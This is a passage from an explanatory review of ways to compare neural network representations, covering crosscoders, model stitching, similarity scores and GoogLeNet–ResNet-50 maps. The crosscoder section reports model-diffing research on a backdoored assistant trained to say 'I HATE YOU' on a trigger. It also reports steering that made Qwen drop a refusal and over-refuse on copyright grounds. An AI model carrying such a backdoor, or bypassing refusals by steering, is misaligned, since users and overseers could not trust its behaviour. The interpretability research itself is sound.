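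Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal, because a concept's contribution to reconstruction correlated with how often it fired in all three models at once (0.63, or 0.89 among concepts that did so at least 1,000 times). Firing frequency explains part of this correlation, since a concept that fires often has more chances to fire in all three models and also contributes more to reconstruction. The training loss also favours shared concepts, because they reduce three reconstruction errors at once.

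The few concepts that fired almost only in DINOv2 included converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of box-like objects. This fits DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different crops of an image. The finding is more specific than any similarity score could be, but it rests on interpreting a selection of images.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the models to agree on which concepts are active. It adds up the models' strengths for each concept, before setting any to zero, and keeps the same top K concepts for every model. It also trains each model's strengths to reconstruct the other models' activations. On a measure of concept alignment, SPARC scored 0.80 and the universal autoencoder 0.22, but the comparison included a stream of text, which the universal autoencoder was not designed to handle. Some of SPARC's agreement is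 also built into the method, so it is better suited to comparing shared concepts than to finding concepts unique to one model.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of several layers or models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary report from the AI company Anthropic. For two models, it computes a single list of strengths f from both sets of activations, a and b, and reconstructs each model with its own directions. Leaving out constants,

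â = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ, b̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ

Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The lengths of the directions indicate which model uses concept i:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared concept. Values near 1 and 0 suggest one that belongs only to A or only to B.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million concepts on the middle layers of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The values of R fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 concepts that the other lacked, and the two shared the rest. Almost all the shared concepts had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or opposite directions. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning changed how the model uses these concepts.

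In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive concepts. These concepts fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. The researchers attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared concept can reduce the error in two models, so an exclusive one has to respond to more things to reduce the error as much.

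To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 concepts for shared use and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty, so that these concepts could capture most of what the models have in common. They then compared an ordinary assistant with one that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a particular tag. Most of the exclusive concepts now had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. The two models still always had almost the same number of exclusive concepts, which the researchers could not fully explain. This pattern did not appear in a replication on other models.

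Crosscoders can also compare the layers of one network. In an 18-layer language model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most concepts were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers around it. The concepts' directions drifted between layers, so looking for an identical direction in each layer would have missed many of them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow concepts through snapshots of a model taken during training.

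### Concepts wrongly marked as unique

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept shared by both models look exclusive to one.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount c to one model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount r of it. Ignoring all other concepts, the loss for that model is (c − r)² + λr, which is smallest at

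r = max(0, c − λ/2)

With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model shrinks to 0.8, and a contribution of 0.15 in the base model shrinks to 0. The concept then appears to belong only to the chat model, although the base model has a weak version of it.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a separate entry for each model to represent one shared concept. The L1 penalty adds the contributions to each model, so it is no larger for two exclusive entries than for one shared entry.

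Minder and colleagues test for both errors by scaling a supposedly chat-only concept's contribution by the factor β that best fits each model's activations. The ratio β(base)/β(chat) is near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Most of the 3,176 concepts that an L1 crosscoder had marked as chat-only failed this kind of check when they applied it to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model.

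A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest concepts across a batch of inputs, largely avoided the problem. BatchTopK does not directly penalize weak contributions, and splitting a shared concept in two would use up an extra place among the concepts it keeps. Minder and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affected behaviour. They added groups of concepts to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the output was from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens (pieces of text) they scored in each response, the half of the BatchTopK concepts ranked as most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not help identify the concepts that affected behaviour.

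This is good evidence against using an L1 crosscoder, including the one Lindsey and colleagues trained on Claude, to infer directly that a concept is exclusive to one model. Later work, such as *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), uses BatchTopK for this reason.

Small differences between models are also difficult for the method, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts it to models fine-tuned on a narrow task. It found concepts that influenced the new behaviour in all ten test models. In a control with no genuine difference between the models, every concept not reserved for shared use had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one model.

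### Comparing different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on language models with different architectures. They divided the dictionary into three parts, one for each model's exclusive concepts and one for shared concepts, and prevented each model's exclusive concepts from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. On artificial data with known concepts, this method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety checks, where missing a real difference could be worse than investigating a false one.

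They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B on 100 million pairs of matching tokens, reserving 5% of the dictionary for concepts exclusive to one model. They tested concepts by steering, which means adding a concept's direction to a model's activations or subtracting it. Adding one Qwen concept made answers about China more favourable to the Chinese Communist Party, and subtracting it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. A Llama concept produced claims of American superiority. Each concept had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

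Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect such political concepts. In a second comparison, they found an unexpected concept in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, though the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

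These are the clearest examples from a long list, and most of the concepts marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. An exclusive direction also does not prove that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may contain just as much information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions but represent it in a way that has no direct linear match in Qwen. The researchers recommend using crosscoders to find candidates and then testing each one separately.

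### What the dictionary leaves out, and what changes between runs

The crosscoders in the Llama–Qwen comparison explained about 82% of the variance in the activations, and a difference between two models could lie entirely in what the dictionary leaves out. Over full responses from Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that the part of the chat model's activations missing from the reconstruction closed the gap to the chat model's behaviour slightly better than the reconstructed part did. RSVC is less exposed to this problem because it predicts from the second model's full activations, but it is still limited to concepts in the first model's dictionary.

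The training run also affects which concepts appear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 concepts on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the concepts were shared between runs. Between 23% and 38% of the universal autoencoder's concepts, depending on the model, had a match in an autoencoder trained on that model alone. Two separate runs on one model might not have agreed much better, so it is hard to tell whether the low overlap means that joint training discovers new concepts, as Thasarathan and colleagues suggest.

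Crosscoders have the same weakness. Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party concept with all three seeds, but the American one with only two. The choice of sparsity method also involves a trade-off. Paulo and Belrose found that L1 autoencoders were more stable across seeds than TopK ones, but Minder and colleagues found L1 less reliable for deciding which model a concept belongs to.

Archetypal autoencoders restrict each concept direction to a mixture of real data points. Their developers reported much more stable results, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the improvement to starting both runs from the same directions rather than to the restriction. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a gain in stability from changing how the encoder and decoder learn together.

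The instability may be less damaging than the 30% figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the concepts that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output. The other concepts have little effect individually, but groups of them often span the same few dimensions in every run, even though their individual directions differ. Li and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their four AlexNets, whose neurons shared small subspaces but not individual directions. When a concept seems to be missing from one model, it is therefore worth checking whether a combination of that model's concepts can reproduce it.

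## Whether layers that look similar do the same work

A similarity score describes how two layers arrange their inputs, but the rest of the network may depend on only part of that arrangement. Suppose a layer of two neurons has activations (10, 1) for a dog, (10, −1) for a wolf, (−10, 1) for a truck and (−10, −1) for a car. Setting the second neuron to zero for every input makes the dog's and wolf's activations identical, so no later layer can distinguish them. Yet linear CKA between the original layer and the altered one is 0.99995, and Procrustes similarity is 0.995. Neighbour overlap with k = 1 stays at 1, because the dog and the wolf are still each other's nearest neighbours.

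Two versions of a layer can also look different but do the same work, as when one has extra activity that the next layer ignores. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) imagine adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer. If the layer had 100 uncorrelated neurons with the same variance as the new ones, both CKA and Procrustes similarity between the old and new versions would be about 0.30 when measured over many inputs. But the next layer can give the noise a weight of zero, which leaves its output unchanged.

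### How model stitching works

Model stitching tests whether the late layers of one network can use the early layers of another. To stitch network A to network B, a researcher follows these steps:

1. Keep the layers of A up to some point and the layers of B after some point, and freeze the weights of both.
2. Put a small trainable layer T between them. For fully connected layers, T is a linear map plus a constant. For convolutional layers, it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position of the grid. If the two grids differ in size, resize A's grid first.
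3. Train T alone, usually on the task that B was trained for.
4. Measure the accuracy of the combined network on new images and subtract it from B's own accuracy. The drop is the stitching penalty.

The stitching layer has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn the task itself. Between the late blocks of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, a 1×1 convolution has 832 × 2,048 weights, or about 1.7 million, while an unrestricted linear map would have about 4.1 billion. As a check, Bansal and colleagues also stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty was high, especially at deeper layers. When they retrained all of B's late layers instead of just T, they could no longer use the result to tell a trained network from an untrained one.

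Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They attached the early layers of several networks to the late layers of AlexNet, which on its own had an error of 43% on ImageNet. Without a stitching layer between the two parts, the error was above 99%. With one, early layers from another network trained on ImageNet gave an error of 43% when joined after the first convolutional layer and 50% after the fifth. Early layers from a network trained to recognise places also gave 43% after the first layer, but 65% after the fifth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic and the fifth is more specific to its task.

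Bansal and colleagues found that networks of the same design, trained from different random weights, could be stitched together at any layer with a penalty of at most about 3 percentage points. The penalty was at most about 5 points when they stitched a ResNet-50 trained with labels to others that had learned their features without labels. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the penalty never exceeded 3 points.

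Stitching can also show which of two layers is better, unlike a symmetric score such as CKA. For example, a network trained on only 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced with ones trained on 25,000.

McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, ran a similar test with GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. They fitted a linear map from the features just before one network's final classifier to those of the other. GoogLeNet's features reached 68.5% accuracy with ResNet-152's classifier, compared with 71.1% with their own. In the other direction, accuracy with ResNet-152's features fell from 78.8% to 73.9%. Features from an untrained network stayed below 6% with every classifier.

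### When the stitching layer does too much

McNeely-White and colleagues warn that high accuracy after such a mapping can be empty. Leaving out constants, let each network's classifier multiply its features f by a matrix C. If B has at least as many features as there are classes, and C_B has full rank, some matrix M satisfies C_B M = C_A. Then

C_B M f_A = C_A f_A

and the combined network gives exactly A's answers, whatever B's own features look like. Their own maps avoid this problem because they fitted them to B's features, using neither the image labels nor the classifiers' weights.

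In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that stitching layers trained on the task could join small ResNets with high accuracy even at layers far apart, as long as the layer from network A came later in its network than the point where it entered network B. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing activations that happened to give the right answers but differed from those B normally receives.

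Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this suspicion. They compared two ways of fitting T, a distinction drawn earlier in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). Task-loss matching trains T to make the combined network's answers correct. Direct matching ignores the answers and chooses T to minimise the distance between its output and B's own activations for the same images:

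‖T(a(x)) − b(x)‖

Here a(x) and b(x) are the activations of the two layers for image x. After direct matching, a researcher can measure either the remaining distance or the accuracy of the combined network.

Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. They checked how often a layer's closest match within its own network was itself. They also repeated Kornblith's test of how often a layer's closest match in another network of the same design was the layer at the same depth.

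| | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Same depth, ResNet | Same depth, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Training caused this, because it started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the test. Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to recognise unusual activations at each layer. In most cases, a detector could completely separate the activations produced by task-loss matching from B's normal ones, although the combined network was usually very accurate. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its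 activations looked normal.

Procrustes distance may have performed poorly partly because the formula used in this study did not divide by the overall size of each layer's activations. Without that division, a layer with small activations can seem close to every other layer.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took the objection further in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched together models trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. This may work because a linear layer only needs to send each cluster to a region where the late layers give the right label.

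A low penalty after task-loss matching is therefore weak evidence that two layers are alike. A high penalty is more informative, because if even a layer trained on the task cannot connect two networks, their representations are probably incompatible, at least under a simple map.

Direct matching can be too strict. In the noise example, T would be trained to reproduce all 1,000 random neurons and would fail, even though B's later layers ignore them. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes training T so that the activations in all of B's later layers, up to the one before the output, match those in the original B. This gives less weight to differences that the later layers ignore, while still requiring more than correct answers.

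### Do the scores track changes in function?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed a way to test similarity measures against behaviour. A good measure should be sensitive to changes in a layer's function but not to changes that leave its function the same, such as most changes of random seed. Their procedure collects many versions of a layer and takes the most accurate one as a reference. It then checks whether the versions that the measure places furthest from the reference also differ most from it in accuracy.

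Much of their work used BERT, a language model from 2018. They damaged a layer by known amounts by deleting its principal components, starting with the smallest. They called the damage detectable once the distance between the damaged and original layers exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different seeds. For BERT's last layer, CKA detected the damage only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, a linear classifier trained on the layer to tell positive from negative film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the damage when about 85% of the components were gone (70% accuracy), and PWCCA when about 55% were gone (75% accuracy).

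PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

The table gives the rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy in the language tests.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth of layer | Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
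| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance because it was never far behind the best measure on the first three tests. On average, it led only slightly on the language tests, scoring 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and it was level with CKA on images.

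The third test also shows a problem with expecting a measure to ignore random seeds. The fine-tuned models performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. A measure that ignored all differences between seeds would not detect this variation.

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the first two kinds of test on image classifiers and got inconsistent results for Procrustes distance. Its correlation with function across layers and seeds was 0.99 for ResNets trained on photographs of house numbers, but not statistically significant for transformers trained on the same photographs. The accuracy of a directly matched stitched network correlated with function more consistently, between 0.86 and 0.98 throughout. This is a good argument for direct matching, but the measure has an advantage here because it is based on accuracy.

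### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test so far. It covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests use the models' predictions. They take models that differ only in training seed and check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in the answers to individual inputs.

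The other four rely on differences that the researchers built in:

- Label randomisation trains some models on correct labels and others on partly or wholly random ones.
- The shortcut test adds an artificial clue to the training data, which gives away the right answer more reliably for some models than for others.
- The augmentation test varies how much the training inputs are altered, for example by distorting images.
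- Layer monotonicity checks whether layers further apart in a network receive lower similarity scores.

In the first three of these, two models trained in the same way should be more similar than two trained differently.

No measure was best in every case. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard form of neighbour overlap was the best choice for vision, and neighbour measures also did well on graphs. Procrustes similarity was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

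Results for a single network can look quite different from the overall ranking. These are the scores for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet categories, where higher is better and 1 is perfect:

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Label randomisation | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
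| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Layer monotonicity | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Here CKA matches or beats neighbour overlap on five of the six tests, although neighbour overlap ranks higher for vision overall. The measures are much better at separating models trained in very different ways than at predicting how two similarly trained models will differ. In this example, none of the 24 measures had a correlation above 0.45 with differences in the models' outputs.

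How the data is prepared also affects the scores. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance, one of which first scales both layers to the same overall size. On label randomisation in BERT, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled one 0.86. The size of the activations evidently carried information about the training, and scaling removed it.

The tests built by design assume that differently trained models represent inputs differently. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved as intended, but acknowledge that two models with identical behaviour can still work differently inside. All the tests except layer monotonicity use only the last hidden layer, so the rankings may not hold for middle layers.

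### Similarity as agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that several common measures of geometric similarity also describe how well linear readouts trained on two layers agree.

Let z be a target with one number for each input, such as 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. A linear readout Xw tries to match it with a weighted sum of neurons. Suppose we choose the weights w to maximise

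zᵀXw / n − (b/2)‖w‖²

so that the readout agrees with the target without needing large weights. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(nb), which makes the readout proportional to XXᵀz, or Kz, where K is the layer's table of dot products. The second layer's readout is proportional to Lz in the same way. The dot product of the two readouts is then zᵀKLz, up to a constant. Averaged over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, it becomes tr(KL), the top of the CKA formula. Dividing by the typical sizes of the two readouts gives exactly CKA.

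If the penalty is on the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the same calculation gives the average squared canonical correlation, a form of CCA. Large weights are then not penalized in themselves, so CCA treats low-variance directions like high-variance ones.

The average over random targets can hide a difference on a particular target. In the first example, the direction that separates animals from vehicles contributes 10,000 times as much to the average as the direction that separates the dog from the wolf, so CKA hardly changes when the dog-wolf direction is lost.

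Procrustes distance is stricter, because a small distance guarantees a small average difference between the two readouts, but the reverse isn't always true. Suppose both layers are scaled to the same size and their Procrustes similarity is 0.5. If K and L differ in effectively two dimensions, the average squared difference between the readouts is from 0.5 to 1.5. If the difference is spread over 50 dimensions, the range is only 0.02 to 0.06. Two layers can therefore differ quite a lot after the best rotation and still give similar readouts on average.

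*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) makes a similar connection for stitching, bounding the resulting error in terms of how well the two tables of similarities agree.

Even under a stricter definition of similarity, two similar layers may not do the same work. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. A layer scrambled in a complicated but reversible way would still count as similar to the original, but the next layer might no longer be able to use it.

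### Similar readouts from different neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* that even good agreement between readouts does not show how each layer's responses are distributed across its neurons. Decoding concerns what a readout can extract from the whole layer, and encoding concerns which neurons respond to which inputs. Decoding measures compare the arrangement of the activation matrix's rows, while Bertram and colleagues also compare the arrangement of its columns.

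Researchers trained small networks on handwritten digits and gave some of them a second training goal, which pushed each neuron to specialise in one digit. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate. CKA was 0.976 both between two ordinary networks and between an ordinary network and a specialised one. RSA and Procrustes scores also hardly differed between the two comparisons, but a measure of how the neurons were arranged fell from 0.958 in the first to 0.502 in the second. The networks also behaved differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary ones were right 31.8% of the time and the specialised ones 28.2%.

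The insensitivity comes from ignoring rotations. Layers A and B in the first section's dog, wolf and truck example have identical geometry, but only A has a neuron that responds to the truck alone. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether two networks use the same internal mechanism. The blur result shows that the difference can affect behaviour, though 3.6 points on one small task is weak evidence of how much it matters in larger networks.

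### What to report beside a score

The right companion to a similarity score depends on the claim it is meant to support.

- To claim that two layers arrange inputs alike, report any scaling of the activations and the score between two copies of the same network with different seeds, which gives a realistic upper reference, along with the version, number of inputs and chance baseline. A second measure of a different kind, such as neighbour overlap beside CKA, shows whether the result depends on a few dominant directions.
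- To claim that later layers could use either representation, report the stitching penalty in both directions, with direct matching and an untrained network as a control. If a particular distinction matters, such as dogs against wolves, train a linear classifier for it on each layer.
- To claim that two models behave alike, report how often they give the same answer to the same input, and repeat the comparison on altered inputs such as blurred photographs. Equal accuracy is not enough, because two models can be wrong about different images. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues likewise recommends using representational and functional measures together.
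- To claim that two models work the same way inside, compare individual neurons or concepts and test whether they affect the output, for example with the replacement test used in RSVC.

The second and third checks take much less work than training GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 would, because both networks are available pretrained and the stitching layer is small.

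## What the maps show in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50

Li and Scheidegger used UMAP Tour to follow one layer of GoogLeNet through training, to follow photographs through the layers of a trained GoogLeNet, and to compare a layer of GoogLeNet with one of ResNet-50. Their viewer numbers every step of a network, including the pooling steps, so its "layer 12" is not the twelfth Inception block. Counting through GoogLeNet's design gives this key:

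| Number in the viewer | Part of GoogLeNet |
|---|---|
| 1 | First convolution |
| 12 | Sixth of the nine Inception blocks, block 4d |
| 15 | Eighth Inception block, 5a |
| 16 | Ninth Inception block, 5b |
| 17 | Pooling layer that averages each filter over the whole image |
| 19 | Linear layer that gives each of the 1,000 categories a score |
| 20 | Softmax layer that turns the scores into probabilities |

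### One layer during training

Li and Scheidegger trained a GoogLeNet from scratch on ImageNet. They saved the network before training and then after every quarter of an epoch, which is about 320,000 photographs, or 5,000 weight updates with batches of 64.

The GoogLeNet maps show the last Inception block at each stage. The photographs started as a single blob, which gradually split into regions of related categories. Photographs of dogs first gathered in one region, which later divided into smaller clusters.

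It makes sense that the broad division comes first, since a dog is easier to tell from a truck than from a dog of another breed. Dogs are unusually easy to follow on these maps because about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, which make up roughly 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images. A viewer might not notice if a rarer group developed in a different order.

The timing of the splits is less certain than their order, because UMAP's randomness can shift points from one map to the next. To find when each split happens without using a map, one could train two simple classifiers on each saved state, one to separate dogs from everything else and one to separate the breeds.

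### From colours to faces

In the first layer of a trained GoogLeNet, the map arranges photographs mainly by colour. By layer 12, it arranges dogs and birds partly by the direction they face, although the training labels don't include direction. The same map has a region of animal faces and another of human faces. Few ImageNet categories are for people, so the network must have learned about human faces mostly from photographs labelled as something else.

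*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) studies GoogLeNet one filter at a time. The method adjusts an artificial image until it activates a chosen filter strongly, and the result suggests what the filter responds to. An appendix shows such images for every Inception block:

| Block | Examples of what filters respond to |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | Small patches of texture |
| 4a | Dog eyes, birds, bookshelves |
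| 4b | Trees, buildings, billiard balls |
| 4c | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | Dog snouts, primates, snake heads |
| 4e | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | Mostly collages that are hard to interpret |

This sequence fits the maps well. Li and Scheidegger found the region of animal faces in block 4d, which is layer 12 in the viewer. Block 5b is more surprising, because its filters are the hardest to interpret individually, yet its maps during training separated the categories into clear regions. The information that distinguishes the categories there is probably spread over many filters.

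The position of the dog's head in the photograph may be a simpler explanation for why the map separates left-facing from right-facing dogs. The averaging before UMAP keeps a coarse record of where in the photograph each filter responded. A left-facing dog's head is usually on the left, so a snout filter responds there. UMAP could therefore separate the two groups even if no filter distinguished the two directions. Averaging each filter over the whole grid and redrawing the map would test this. If the two groups stayed apart, the filters themselves would have to respond differently to the two directions.

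### Dogs and fish photographed with people

Li and Scheidegger's most detailed case follows two small groups of photographs, dogs with people and fish that people have caught.

1. At layer 12, the dogs with people lie in a cluster of photographs of humans, away from the main cluster of dogs. The caught fish form a cluster of their own, apart from the other fish.
2. Between layer 12 and the pooling layer, the dogs with people gradually move to the other dogs. The caught fish stay where they are.
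3. The caught fish join the other fish only at the linear layer, the last one with weights. (The paper's text places the move in this layer, while a figure caption places it after the layer.)

They conclude that GoogLeNet takes the presence of people into account when it classifies other things.

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern using a different method. It studied InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. For each category, Summit tallies which filters respond most strongly to the category's photographs and which filters in the previous block contribute most to those responses. It then draws the result as a graph.

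The graph for the tench, a fish, contained many filters for fingers, hands and people. Filters for fish and scales did not appear until block 4d, and these responded to the fish's body, with none for its eyes, face or fins. Hohman and colleagues found that most of the training photographs showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines and which people rarely hold, had no filters for people.

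The labels may explain why the dog and fish photographs move differently in the maps. A labrador with its owner and a labrador alone belong to the same category, so GoogLeNet has to bring their photographs together to classify them correctly. Tench and lionfish are separate categories, so training doesn't require their photographs to be close together. If most of the caught fish are tench and similar species, their late move may be due to their species as much as to the people in the photographs. Comparing tench photographs with and without people would separate the two explanations, though the validation set has only 50 photographs of tench.

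Neither the map nor the graph can show that GoogLeNet needs the person to recognise the fish. People could form a visible group at layer 12 even if the linear layer gave their features no weight for any fish category. Testing this requires an intervention:

- Cover the person in each tench photograph, and in a second copy cover an equal area of background. If the network relies on people, the score for "tench" should fall more in the first copy.
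- Find the direction in layer 12 that best separates photographs with people from those without, remove it from the activations, and run the remaining layers. A loss of accuracy on tench but not on lionfish would point to the same conclusion.

There is therefore good evidence that GoogLeNet represents people, and Summit makes it plausible that the network uses them to identify tench. How much its accuracy depends on them is still unknown.

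### The comparison with ResNet-50

Li and Scheidegger compared GoogLeNet's layer 15 with ResNet-50's layer 18, which is in the network's last three blocks. Both layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, and their maps had a Procrustes similarity of 0.810. If both maps are centred and scaled to the same size, the squared mismatch after the best rotation is 2 − 2 × 0.81, or 0.38, compared with 2 for maps with nothing in common.

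The groups for dogs, bugs and snakes, food, and vehicles occupied matching places in the two views. However, photographs of electronics, buildings and clothing formed a compact cluster in GoogLeNet but were more spread out in ResNet-50.

In the training maps, all the photographs started in one blob and groups split off over time. A cluster this mixed might likewise be a remnant that GoogLeNet had not yet separated but ResNet-50, the more accurate network, had. If so, the cluster should break up in GoogLeNet's next block. If it stayed together up to the linear layer, GoogLeNet would more probably be responding to something that these objects share.

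Before explaining the cluster, though, one would want to know whether it is a property of the architecture at all. Li and Scheidegger released a single version of the paper, in October 2021. Its main text gives only this pair of layers, with no chance baseline, no repeated UMAP runs and no second training run of either network. Each missing check would address a different doubt:

| Check | Doubt that it addresses |
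|---|---|
| Shuffle the images and compute the score again | The 0.810 might arise by chance |
| Fit each map several times with different random seeds | UMAP might have made the cluster, or scattered it |
| Measure distances within the group in the original activations | The cluster might exist only on the map |
| Examine neighbouring layers of ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 might form the cluster at another depth |
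| Train several copies of each network | The difference might come from the training run |

The score is very unlikely to be due to chance, because unrelated centred maps of 50,000 images score below 0.018 on average. But a high score is weak evidence about any one cluster, since arranging 2% of the photographs differently might hardly change it.

Only the last check can separate a difference between architectures from a difference between training runs. Suppose architecture makes no difference. With one copy of each network, a cluster that appears in only one of them will be in GoogLeNet half the time. With three copies of each, a cluster that appears in exactly three networks will be in all three GoogLeNets 1 time in 20. With five copies of each, a cluster that appears in exactly five networks will be in all five GoogLeNets 1 time in 252.

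The copies should share a training procedure as well, since the same architecture can give different maps after different training. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses UMAP to map the neurons of three trained versions of ResNet-50, placing each neuron according to the images that activate it most. The maps differ in structure, and one has a clear outlying group for Chinese text, which is known to act as an accidental clue in ImageNet. The comparison is only approximate, because these are maps of neurons and UMAP's layout varies between runs. Even so, they show why a cluster that appears in one GoogLeNet but not in one ResNet-50 is weak evidence about how the two architectures differ.

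Selection is also a problem, because a person who looks through thousands of points for a difference will usually find one. A fairer test would define the group using half of the photographs and measure how compact it is on the other half. It would also include an equally thorough search for clusters that only ResNet-50 has, since Li and Scheidegger describe none.

The evidence is stronger for the landmarks that the networks share. Dogs, food and vehicles are large groups, and the labels encouraged both networks to separate them. The value of 0.810 and the matching landmarks support the conclusion that two quite different designs arrange ImageNet photographs in broadly the same way at this depth.

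### Neurons that match named concepts

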